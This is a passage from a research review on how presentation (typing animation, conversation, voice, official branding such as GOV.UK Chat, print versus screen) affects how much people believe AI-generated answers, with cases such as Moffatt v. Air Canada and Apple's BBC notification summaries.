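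People found the tool more human-like at the two lower typing speeds, but speed did not reliably change how much they trusted it. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust averaged 0.81 at the lowest speed, 0.85 at the middle speed and 0.71 at the highest. Trust fell only when the letters appeared backwards or in random order. One participant did say that slow typing gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which suggested an accurate answer. The texts were stories and business writing, so the experiment did not test whether typing makes factual errors harder to notice.

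Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's experiment is more direct evidence against the typing explanation, because its ChatGPT format lowered discernment even though it was also shown as still images.

That loss came mainly from higher belief in false texts, which suggests that the important difference is whether the texts contain errors. Huschens and colleagues checked their AI-written texts, found no major mistakes, and thought this accuracy might explain the high ratings in every layout. Anderl and colleagues, by contrast, report that differences in discernment strongly drove their effects. If a conversation mainly makes errors harder to notice, it should have little effect on texts without errors.

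Differences in measurement are a weaker explanation. Huschens and colleagues used 11 adjectives and Anderl and colleagues used three, but both lists included "accurate" and "trustworthy". Anderl's three ratings were also less consistent with one another, which should have made an effect harder to find. The comprehension questions may have mattered more, because Huschens's participants answered two after every text and so had a reason to read carefully in every layout.

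The null result is therefore good evidence that a chatbot's layout does not make accurate, uncontroversial text more credible, but it leaves open whether the layout affects the credibility of inaccurate text.

### Possible explanations for the effect

Anderl and colleagues measured four things that might explain why people believed conversational answers more. Participants rated how strongly they felt they were dealing with an intelligent being (social presence), how easy the information was to process, how much they enjoyed it and how much mental effort they made. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7, except effort, which is from 0 to 100.

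| Measure | Experiment | Page | Chat | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence | First | 2.49 | 3.72 | 3.41 |
| | Second | 2.56 | 3.53 | 3.26 |
| Ease of processing | First | 5.97 | 5.95 | 5.61 |
| | Second | 5.90 | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Enjoyment | First | 5.24 | 4.96 | 4.60 |
| | Second | 4.53 | 4.99 | 4.32 |
| Mental effort | First | 85.9 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| | Second | 72.8 | 75.2 | 77.5 |

Effort did not differ reliably between channels. This counts against the idea that people notice fewer errors in conversation because they think less about it, although people may not judge their own effort well. The researchers analysed the other three measures as possible mediators, meaning steps through which the channel might affect credibility. A mediation analysis divides the channel's total effect into parts:

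total effect = direct effect + the sum, over all mediators, of (effect of the channel on the mediator × association of the mediator with credibility)

People reported more social presence with the two conversational assistants, and those who reported more of it gave higher credibility ratings, so the indirect effect through social presence was positive. People who found the information easier to process also gave higher ratings, but the assistants scored lower on ease, mainly because speech was harder to follow, so that indirect effect was negative. The indirect effect through enjoyment was also negative in the first experiment. These effects roughly cancelled out, and accounting for them left the direct effect about as large as before. The analysis is consistent with social presence raising credibility, but social presence, ease and enjoyment together explain little of the difference between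 conversation and page.

The analysis can't establish causes, as Anderl and colleagues acknowledge. They assigned people to channels at random but did not control how much social presence or enjoyment anyone felt, so the association between each mediator and credibility is only a correlation. People who like new technology, for example, might both report more social presence and give higher credibility ratings. Participants also reported on the mediators after rating all the answers, and someone who found the answers convincing may have enjoyed them more as a result.

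The mediators also can't explain why flawed answers gained more than accurate ones, because each participant rated social presence only once, for the whole set of answers.

Experiments that change how human a chatbot seems provide better evidence about social presence. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people took part in more than 2,000 exchanges with a real chatbot. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show three levels of warmth and three of competence. Raising warmth from the lowest level to the highest increased the chatbot's human-likeness by 1.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but increased trust by only 0.6. The same change in competence increased trust by 2.3 points without reliably changing human-likeness.

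A chatbot can therefore seem much more human yet gain only a little trust. However, the instructions about competence changed what the chatbot wrote, so that part of the result is about content. Participants were also mostly young, and they rated their trust in the chatbot, which may differ from belief in a particular answer.

### When people take part in the conversation

Anderl's participants watched recordings of someone else asking questions that the researchers had chosen, instead of asking their own. Anderl and colleagues expect the effect of conversation to be stronger for people who take part, since a real exchange should create more social presence. But people who take part can also ask follow-up questions, which could expose a mistake. The recordings also imitated ChatGPT as it was in March 2023, and chatbots now often search the web before answering.

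It is difficult to keep the content of a conversation the same as that of a page. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) distinguishes AI dialogues from static fact-checks because a dialogue responds to each person's own reasons for a belief. If the dialogue is more convincing, the cause may be the conversational form or the better-tailored arguments.

The largest experiments have this problem. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Most discussed a political issue with a language model that tried to persuade them, while some instead read a 200-word AI-written message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another. On a 100-point scale of agreement, people moved by roughly 10 points after a conversation and 7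 after a message. In the experiment that included a follow-up a month later, more than a third of the conversation's effect remained.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough to convey far more than 200 words of content. That content seems to have mattered a great deal. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. If that relationship were causal, ten more claims would explain the whole three-point advantage of conversation. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people were not simply responding to better information.

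*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found conversations more persuasive than static hints, by 42% to 17% on its measure of successful persuasion.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) reports an experiment in Hebrew that found no persuasive advantage for conversation. Participants answered five yes-or-no questions on public policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. They then either read a chatbot's paragraph on each question or discussed the questions with the chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, and answered again. People changed 18.4% of their answers after reading and 19.2% after chatting.

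The two figures are close, but each group had only 50 people. Even if all 250 answers in a group were independent, the uncertainty would range from about 6 points in favour of reading to nearly 8 in favour of chatting. The smaller relative advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found, 41%, would be 7.5 points here, just inside that range. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without reading or discussing anything, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the chatbot.

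Scripted chatbots present fixed material in a conversation, so researchers can use them to separate the effect of form from that of content. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged loan applications with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Some saw explanations of the advice on a dashboard, others got the same types of explanation from a scripted chatbot, and others could question a chatbot powered by a language model.

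The scripted chatbot and the dashboard did not differ reliably in trust or reliance. The freer chatbot made people more likely to follow bad advice. When people had decided correctly before the AI system gave them wrong advice, they kept their decision 29% of the time with the dashboard, 23% with the scripted chatbot and 11% with the freer one. Only the difference between the dashboard and the freer chatbot was reliable. People who used the freer chatbot also had a poorer understanding of which features of an application mattered, although they spent the most time on the task.

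*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports that, in mock witness interviews, a chatbot that generated its own replies produced more false memories than either a survey or a chatbot with a fixed script. The survey and the scripted chatbot produced about the same number.

These two experiments suggest that a conversation influences people mainly when its content adapts to them, but they don't rule out a smaller effect of the form itself. Each group in the study by He and colleagues had only about 60 people, too few to detect an effect as small as the loss of discernment in Anderl's experiments. Besides fitting its arguments to the person, a chatbot that generates its replies may also sound more fluent and attentive than a scripted one.

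People may also know that a chatbot needs checking. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks. Participants were no more willing to base a decision on the chatbot alone than on the dashboard, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot when they could check its output against another source. These were stated intentions, and He's results show that actual decisions can be worse than such intentions suggest.

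Persuasion experiments may also overstate the effects of ordinary use because their exchanges are long. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that its conversations, which had a median length of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Asking a chatbot about a benefit deadline and reading one reply is closer to Anderl's experiments.

### Warmth and personal tailoring

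Conversation also lets a chatbot be friendly and refer to what it knows about the user. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment with 407 people that varied both while keeping the arguments the same. Participants read about a fictional city's flood barrier and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. They then chatted with an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. The tailored version explained its points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

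The plain assistant, neither warm nor tailored, persuaded people most. An assistant that was only warm or only tailored was less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts, while one that was both did about as well as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have made the attempt to persuade more obvious, or that the added analogies diluted the arguments. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer. When the analysis controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer reliable.

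Neither feature detectably changed what people decided. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. All of them had a conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the same arguments on a page would have changed as many minds. There was also no correct decision, so following the assistant was not necessarily a mistake.

In Hackenburg's experiments, giving the models information about each person, or training them to use it, added only 0.43 points of persuasion on average. This also suggests that knowing who someone is may matter less than having relevant facts to offer in reply.

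Warmth looks more harmful when answers can be right or wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them incorrectly. People agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found that a friendly tone could make health workers quicker to agree without reflection when they thought they already knew the answer.

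This result may differ from the flood experiment's because the tasks were different. People who are unsure of a fact may take friendliness as a reason to accept the answer, while people weighing arguments against expert advice may take it as salesmanship. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

Participants in *The Decision to Verify* could look up any answer, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and their existing trust in chatbots predicted whether they checked better than anything about the answers did. Participants who consulted another AI system were more often right, but those who searched the web were not.

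## Answers under the name of a trusted institution

When a benefit office puts a chatbot in its own app, the claimant sees the office's name and logo above every reply. If a reply says the claimant has one month to ask for a review, it looks like the office's own advice. Whether it is depends on what the office did before the reply appeared.

A message can have the same logo and wording whether the office checked it, let an AI system use its name and interface, or had no part in it. In the first case, somebody responsible for the wording read and approved it before publication. In the second, the system writes each reply on the spot, so the claimant is the first person to see it. In the third, an outsider forged the office's name.

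The logo gives the claimant different evidence of accuracy in each case. An error in checked content has got past at least one person whose job was to catch it. A lent name may mean that the office tested the system and knows roughly how often it is right, but that doesn't show whether this particular reply is right. A forged name is no evidence that the reply is accurate.

The best-documented case of a trusted name attached to AI answers is GOV.UK, the British government's main website. Most of the evidence comes from user research by the Government Digital Service, which runs the site and built its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. This research shows what users believed, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the GOV.UK name was the reason.

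### GOV.UK Chat and the crown logo

The unit built its first prototype in 2023 with a model from OpenAI. The system searches GOV.UK for passages relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer from them. Nobody has checked that answer, although civil servants have checked the passages it is based on.

The Government Digital Service invited 1,000 people to try its chatbot after testing it with colleagues and a dozen users. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), it reported that some of them "underestimated or dismissed" the risk of error because of the credibility and duty of care they associated with GOV.UK. It did not say how many. Experts who assessed a sample of answers found that their accuracy was below the standard required for GOV.UK, and the team saw a few cases of invented information. Even so, nearly 70% of the 157 people in the survey data found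 the answers useful.

Ten months later, in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the Government Digital Service described the misunderstandings in more detail. Some users thought an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Some thought answers could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK. Some were confident they would spot any mistake.

Only the belief about GOV.UK information depends on the institution's name. It is understandable, because the pages are reliable and the chatbot draws on nothing else, but a model can still pick the wrong passage, drop a condition or join two rules that don't belong together. The other two beliefs could arise with any chatbot, though a trusted name may well strengthen them.

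The designers also tested different logos and styles with users and found that the crown logo suggested the tool was trustworthy. Users took links to source pages as a mark of credibility too, although the team had originally listed the sources for its own use, to see which pages the system had picked. A link helps people catch errors only if they open it, so users who are reassured just by seeing one trust the answer more without being better protected from its errors.

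In response, the unit changed how it introduced the chatbot. It had tried a short warning on the start page and then a separate page before the chat, but judged neither effective enough. It replaced them with timed messages inside the chat, which ended in a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages explained that the system could state false information confidently and that all generative AI has this limitation. The chatbot also had an avatar, an emoji in its welcome message and the word "experimental", all meant to set it apart from the rest of GOV.UK.

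After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. The unit called this a lot higher than before, but it had worded the earlier question differently, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Participants who understood the risk could still have trusted the particular answer they were given.

The Government Digital Service then opened the redesigned chatbot to a much larger group, in a pilot that people could join through links on selected business pages (*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). For a second pilot, in the GOV.UK phone app in 2025, it condensed three introductory messages about the technology and its errors into one (*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026). Three opening screens now cover the chatbot's purpose, the mistakes it can make and its use of conversation data.

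The designers also removed the avatar from the chatbot's messages to save space, and applied the new GOV.UK colours. They wanted the tool to be distinct but recognisably part of the brand. The chatbot therefore looks more like the rest of GOV.UK than it did in 2024. The unit gave no new figure for how many users understand the risk.

One piece of feedback from users was that the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected from a government. An official name may therefore raise some expectations and lower others, leading people to expect a tool that is clumsy but always right.

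### How the accuracy score works

In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service reported that the chatbot's accuracy had risen from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers together, and count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. A common reason for failing is that an answer deals with only part of the question, so some of the remaining 10% are incomplete rather than false.

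Behind the single percentage are several separate measures. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service listed factual accuracy and factual completeness as different criteria, alongside others such as whether an answer sticks to the retrieved pages. The official record of the tool from DSIT, the government department to which the unit belongs, adds that a language model scores answers for factual precision and factual recall. The team has sets of questions paired with ideal answers for such tests. In their usual form, the two measures are:

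factual precision = correct facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer

factual recall = facts from the ideal answer that the answer includes ÷ all facts in the ideal answer

Suppose the ideal answer about a benefit decision says that the claimant has one month to ask for a review and that the office may accept a late request if there is a good reason. A reply that gives only the time limit has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Nothing in it is false, but a claimant in the fifth week who relies on it will give up a review she could still have had. It is therefore sensible to count incomplete answers as failures, although this makes the headline figure harder to interpret. The unit has not said how the 10% divides between false and incomplete answers.

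It also did not say when it measured the 76%, or whether both scores come from the same set of questions. During the project, Anthropic's Claude replaced the OpenAI model, and the team rebuilt how the chatbot finds and ranks pages. The direction of the change in score is still fairly clear, since experts scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the web pilot and the team reviewed answers to another 1,338 questions in the app pilot.

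According to the unit, the chatbot answers questions about government more accurately than widely used consumer assistants do, which justifies some extra trust in answers under the crown logo. But users who think the answers cannot be wrong are giving them the trust that GOV.UK's own pages have earned, and the chatbot's 90% accuracy is well short of what would justify that.

User satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. In the app pilot, 64% of users were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023, although the answers had improved. The app survey had only 45 responses, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way and could hide a real change. Still, these surveys give no evidence that users can tell a more accurate version from a less accurate one.

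### The launch and the tax questions

The unit made the chatbot available to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and it had performed as well as in the app pilot, the Government Digital Service reported in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Those people were a small share of the app's 563,000 registered users (Civil Service World, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). In the pilots, the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If it answered the same share of the 15,000 questions, and a tenth of those answers were inaccurate or incomplete, people received about 1,300 such answers under the government's name within seven weeks.

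The Government Digital Service's terms of use, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), leave the public to find errors: "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers." The public guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), also calls the tool experimental and tells people to double-check its answers. The human review field in DSIT's record describes review by users, who can see which pages informed an answer and are encouraged by the tool to read them.

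In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that gives tax guidance to people on low incomes, put a series of common tax questions to the GOV.UK chatbot. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), LITRG described one good answer, one wrong one and one that could mislead.

The good answer concerned a person with £5,000 of bank interest who wanted to know whether to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly gave the threshold of £10,000 in savings income and added that other circumstances could still require a return.

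In the wrong answer, the chatbot said that no capital gains tax would arise when someone gives a house to a sister. The tax rules generally treat a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a substantial bill. Nothing in the reply looks odd to a reader who doesn't already know this rule, so even the users who were sure they would notice a mistake could miss this one.

The third question came from a pensioner with a £33,000 pension who asked whether they had to repay a winter heating payment. The chatbot opened with a confident no. That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income. The reply then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but LITRG worried that many people would stop reading after the first sentence.

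LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90%, but it gave no figure and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. The two assessments could both be right, because tax may be harder than the average topic. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), an account of the same tests for professionals, notes that the chatbot does not use the tax authority's manuals, so it works from general guidance alone. The Government Digital Service conceded in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that the chatbot can only be as good as the pages departments publish.

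### Does the name itself raise belief?

None of this research had a control group that saw the same answers without the GOV.UK name. Some users who dismissed the risk of error said the brand was their reason, and in other cases researchers inferred this from what users said, but people are often wrong about why they believe something. These users might have trusted the same fluent answers from an unknown company. When a reader asked in 2024, the team replied that it had not directly compared the chatbot with search, but DSIT later recorded that the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing the site and comparable to search. That comparison covered convenience, not whether users believed the answers, and every option in it carried GOV.UK branding.

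Experiments in related settings give only modest support to the idea that an institution's name affects trust. Removing the brand names made no detectable difference in Anderl's second experiment, and Gaiser and Utz's readers favoured answers from a reputable website over unsourced ones in only one of two experiments. Neither study involved a government, court or hospital, whose names may affect trust more than Wikipedia's.

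In a larger experiment, reported in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw no extra information. Others saw either a bias rating from Ground News, a company that classifies news coverage as left, centre or right, or the reverse of that rating. Another group saw ChatGPT's verdict on whether the headline was accurate.

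The Ground News ratings raised average belief slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did, despite the paper's title. The main difference does not show in the average. ChatGPT's verdicts raised belief in headlines it called accurate and lowered belief in those it called inaccurate, with similar effects across political groups. The Ground News ratings persuaded liberals and moderates more than conservatives. The likes and shares displayed with a headline had no reliable effect (p = 0.19), so displaying a cue is not enough to influence people.

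The experiment suggests that an institution's name will raise belief mainly among people who already accept that institution, and that an average over the whole public could hide gains among some people and losses among others. But the experiment does not cleanly compare an institution with a machine, because a bias rating and a verdict on accuracy are different kinds of information. It also did not put an institution's logo on an AI system's answers.

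A direct test would show everyone the same AI answers in the same interface, some accurate and some flawed, with the crown logo for half of the participants and an invented name for the rest. It would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Gaiser and Utz found for speech, and more to detect a change in discernment. The participants would have to come from somewhere other than GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, which had 10,136 users. Those users had arrived from a government page and knew whose chatbot it was, so hiding the logo from half of them would not have been enough.

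The effect of putting a trusted institution's logo on AI-generated answers is hard to predict. The logo might make readers more likely to believe every answer, or it might make errors stand out more, as an encyclopedia's reputation may do.

### One government, several answers

An institution that lends its name to an AI system may not know what the system is telling people. On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for federal services that runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) quotes the chatbot's promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder, a physician, asked it 37 questions and got both right and wrong answers.

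Reporters found that the replies also changed from one user to the next. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that the chatbot first said Joe Biden had won the 2020 presidential election. The next morning, it refused to answer the question for Lotz and an editor in New Jersey, saying it did not provide political commentary, but it still named Biden when a colleague in Arkansas asked. Later that day, it named Biden for Lotz again.

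There are innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that the model may treat such a question as borderline political, so chance decides whether a given reply handles it as political. The two underlying models may also differ, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the hidden instructions might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants. Outsiders could not determine the cause because the government had not disclosed how it configured the system.

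A printed leaflet from the same government would have given everyone in New Jersey and Arkansas the same text, and anyone who found a mistake could have pointed to it. When an AI answers under the government's name, the reader sees one reply backed by the government's authority and has no way of knowing that a neighbour got a different one.

### Who answers for the mistake

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered what a company owes to people who believe its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied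 for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments. It understood the first to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

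The tribunal treated it as reasonable to believe an answer given under the company's name, even with the correct information one click away. That is close to the opposite of GOV.UK Chat's terms, which rely on the user to follow the link. But the decision does not show that those terms would fail. It sets no binding precedent, it concerned a customer who had paid for a service, and Air Canada did not give the tribunal the contract terms it wanted to rely on. There was also no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model.

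Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the reply, and LITRG advises users of GOV.UK Chat to do the same. An institution's chatbot may word its answer differently next time, so a screenshot may be the only record of what it said.

Apple's dispute with the BBC concerned AI-written content that carried the BBC's name without its agreement. Apple had added a feature to its phones that condensed several notifications from one app into a short AI-written summary, shown under that app's icon. BBC News reported that in December 2024 a summary of its notifications falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of an American health insurer, had shot himself. BBC journalists had written and checked the original headlines, but Apple's software replaced them with a sentence that no journalist had seen and displayed it beside the BBC's icon.

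The BBC complained that its audiences had to be able to trust anything that appeared in its name. More errors followed, including a summary that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final was played. Apple first promised to make clearer which notifications were AI summaries, then suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

The BBC's reputation was a reason to trust its own headlines, but not Apple's summary of them. Nobody at Apple was impersonating the BBC, so the notification was not forgery in the ordinary sense, but that made little difference to a reader deciding whether to believe it. The case also shows that an institution's reputation can be harmed through no decision of its own. It is unknown how many people believed the false summaries or thought less of the BBC as a result.

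### Forged names

Officials have repeatedly warned of forgery. In May 2025 the FBI announced that people had been posing as senior American officials since April, in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials and their contacts. The FBI advised people not to assume that a message sent in a senior official's name was authentic. The Washington Post reported that the State Department warned diplomats in July that an impostor had used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers.

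These warnings show that such messages exist, but not how often people believe them or whether a voice is more convincing than a text. They also show why the usual advice about AI answers, to read the whole reply and open its links, is of little use here. Those checks may expose a chatbot's mistake, but a forger controls the links as well as the words, so the recipient has to confirm the message through a number or address obtained elsewhere.

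### When deferring to an institution is reasonable

An institution's name can be a good reason to trust an answer, so not all of its effect is bias. Few people can work out capital gains tax from the legislation, and those who accept the tax authority's word are usually right to do so. The authority knows the rules, employs people to check its guidance, hears about errors from millions of readers and faces consequences when it misleads them. Someone who trusted its pages no more than an anonymous post would end up with less accurate beliefs.

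This defence fully covers content that the institution has checked. It depends on the checking and on the consequences of failure, and the logo is useful only as a sign of them. It does not justify believing a forged message, because the institution had no part in producing it, though the recipient's mistake may be understandable.

An institution's name justifies some trust in AI answers published under it, but how much depends on the institution. The Government Digital Service tests its chatbot, publishes a score, monitors live answers and limits the system to official guidance. These are reasons to trust GOV.UK Chat more than a general chatbot on a question about childcare or passports, but not as much as the page it links to, especially when the government has told users that they are responsible for checking the answers. An institution that wants its chatbot's answers to be trusted like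 checked content would have to take more responsibility for wrong answers, as the tribunal made Air Canada do.

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can at least open the source page before acting on it. Both governments plan to move beyond answering questions. The Government Digital Service is exploring simple transactions through GOV.UK Chat, and the next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, is meant to let people complete forms and applications. A user who lets the chatbot fill in a benefit claim may have no separate answer to compare with the guidance, and if the chatbot misreads a rule, the claim itself could be wrong.

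## Printed and formal documents

Unlike a chat window, a letter from the benefit office is on paper, looks formal, and is the kind of document that somebody used to have to write and check before sending. Any of these features could make a claimant more willing to believe the letter's statement that she has one month to ask for a review. The three usually came together, but a language model can now fill in a letter or report template in seconds, and an office can post the result without anyone reading it.

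The evidence on documents is weaker than that on voice or conversation. No published experiment seems to have given people the same AI-written text both in a chat window and on paper or in a formal report. Most research uses text written by people and tests one feature at a time.

### Paper and screen

*Medium Matters* (Santana, Livingstone and Cho, 2011) describes a survey from 1998 and 1999 in which respondents rated newspapers as more credible than the internet, television, radio and magazines. The ratings measured general trust in each medium.

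Early comparisons of actual texts also favoured paper. In *Persuasion online or on paper* (2003), students who read persuasive articles on a computer found them harder to understand and less interesting, and the authors less credible, than students who read them on paper. Both versions still changed the students' beliefs.

This advantage seems to have faded. *Readers' View of Credibility Similar for Online, Print* (Payne and Dozier, 2013) found that readers rated a printed newspaper significantly more credible than online news in 2001, but that by 2010 none of the differences was statistically significant. Readers may have distrusted online news because it was unfamiliar, then got used to it. If so, people may get used to chatbots too, and comparisons from 2023 may already be out of date.

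In *The medium can influence the message*, Haddock, Foad and colleagues (2020) gave 80 students an article about reducing obesity, either on an iPad or photocopied to look like a magazine. Some read traditional advice to eat less and move more, and others read advice to use fitness apps. The students found the traditional advice more convincing (4.67 against 3.91), but the researchers reported no effect of the medium on how convincing the article was. With about 40 people per medium, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is more than twice the effect that Gaiser and Utz found for speech.

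The results weakly suggest that the medium matters when it suits the content. Students who read about fitness apps were more interested in losing weight if they read on the iPad (4.95 against 4.38), while the medium made no reliable difference for those who read the traditional advice. The difference between these two effects fell just short of significance (p = 0.067).

Paper may have a clearer advantage for understanding. Haddock and colleagues cite a review of more than 50 studies, with over 170,000 participants, which found that people understood text better on paper than on a screen, especially when the text was informational or time was short. Reichle and Yu (2026) say in *Do we absorb information better on paper, rather than screens?* that the answer depends on the screen. Someone who understands a text better is more likely to notice when it contradicts itself, so paper could improve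 discernment even if it left average belief unchanged.

No experiment described here tested that directly, but some tested whether people take in corrections. Clinton-Lisell and Langowski (2024) had 84 students read two news stories on paper and two on a screen. Each story began with a false claim and later corrected it. The false claims continued to influence the students about equally in both media. A larger experiment, with 476 students in Sydney and Shanghai, compared paper with mobile phones. Corrections changed the conclusions of phone readers less than those of paper readers, mainly in the Shanghai group.

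Eshet-Alkalai and Geri (2010), in *Does the medium affect the message?*, asked 80 eleventh-graders to read news items and found that they read less critically when an item was designed for a different medium from the one they were reading it in. People might likewise read a chatbot's answer less critically when it is pasted into a printed letter, though the experiment was small and took place long before today's chatbots.

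### Typeface and brain images

The best-known test of typeface is a quiz that the film-maker Errol Morris ran on the New York Times website in 2012. He asked readers whether they agreed with a passage claiming that people live in an unusually safe era. The site showed each reader the passage in one of six typefaces. Of the roughly 45,000 people who answered, those who saw Baskerville, a traditional book typeface, agreed more than the rest by one or two percentage points.

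This result is shaky even with so many readers. An 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point gap between two typefaces would require about 17,000 people per typeface, and Morris had about 7,500. One of the six typefaces would also have come first even if typeface had no effect. If the effect is real, it is too small to matter to any one reader of a report.

Scientific-looking pictures once seemed to have a much stronger influence. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) asked students to judge the scientific reasoning in short articles about brain research, which came with a brain scan, a bar chart or no picture. Students rated the reasoning more highly when they saw the scan. According to Lumen Learning's textbook account, *The Replication Crisis*, the results were consistent across three experiments with almost 400 students in total and different stories, images and questions.

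Larger tests did not support this. After failing to build on the original finding, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. Combining their data with the original results, they concluded that a brain image has little or no influence. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, also found no effect in four experiments. They found one in a fifth, in which people could compare a brain image directly with other ways of showing the same data, but someone reading a single report cannot make that comparison.

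BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) gives a possible reason for the failed replications. Michael and colleagues did replicate an earlier finding that neuroscience language makes an explanation more convincing. The article in their brain-image experiments already contained such language, so adding a picture may have made little difference.

This case is a reason to be cautious about small presentation effects in general. McCabe and Castel had a plausible theory and three consistent experiments, but the effect largely disappeared when other researchers tested five times as many people. Some findings about channels have been tested less. For example, the finding that people trust spoken weather forecasts more than written ones comes from a single small experiment.

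### The editing that print used to imply

Printing was once expensive enough that publishers had good reason to check a text before printing it. A reader who trusts a newspaper article more than a web page may therefore be trusting the editors rather than the printed format. If so, people should also believe a text on a screen more when it appears to come from a professional newsroom.

In three experiments, the outlet, producer or format of a news or opinion item made little difference to its credibility. In *The context of content*, a survey experiment with 1,979 people, participants found arguments within news articles equally credible on the website of an interest group and on that of an independent quality newspaper. They found arguments more credible when the article cited experts instead of ordinary citizens. *Attitudes differ for online reporting versus editorials* (Siff, Hrach and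 Alost, 2008) found no significant difference in the believability of an opinion piece whether a professional or a user had produced it. In *The effect of online news delivery platform* (2013), students rated the source of a news item as equally credible whether they saw the item in an online newspaper, on a blog or as video.

Some readers may not notice who published a text. When Columbia Journalism Review changed the magazine brand on an article, one participant said the publication's reputation had not affected their opinion because they had paid no attention to it.

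All these texts were online, and a headed letter or a bound report may suggest more careful checking than a newspaper's website does. The experiments also left readers to infer whether anyone had edited the text. Readers might care a great deal about editing if they were told whether it had taken place.

### From human-written to AI-written documents

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's experiment provides the closest evidence on AI answers. People believed false health texts less in an article format than in a ChatGPT format. This counts against the simple idea that a formal layout makes errors more believable, but the article had no letterhead, signature or official stamp.

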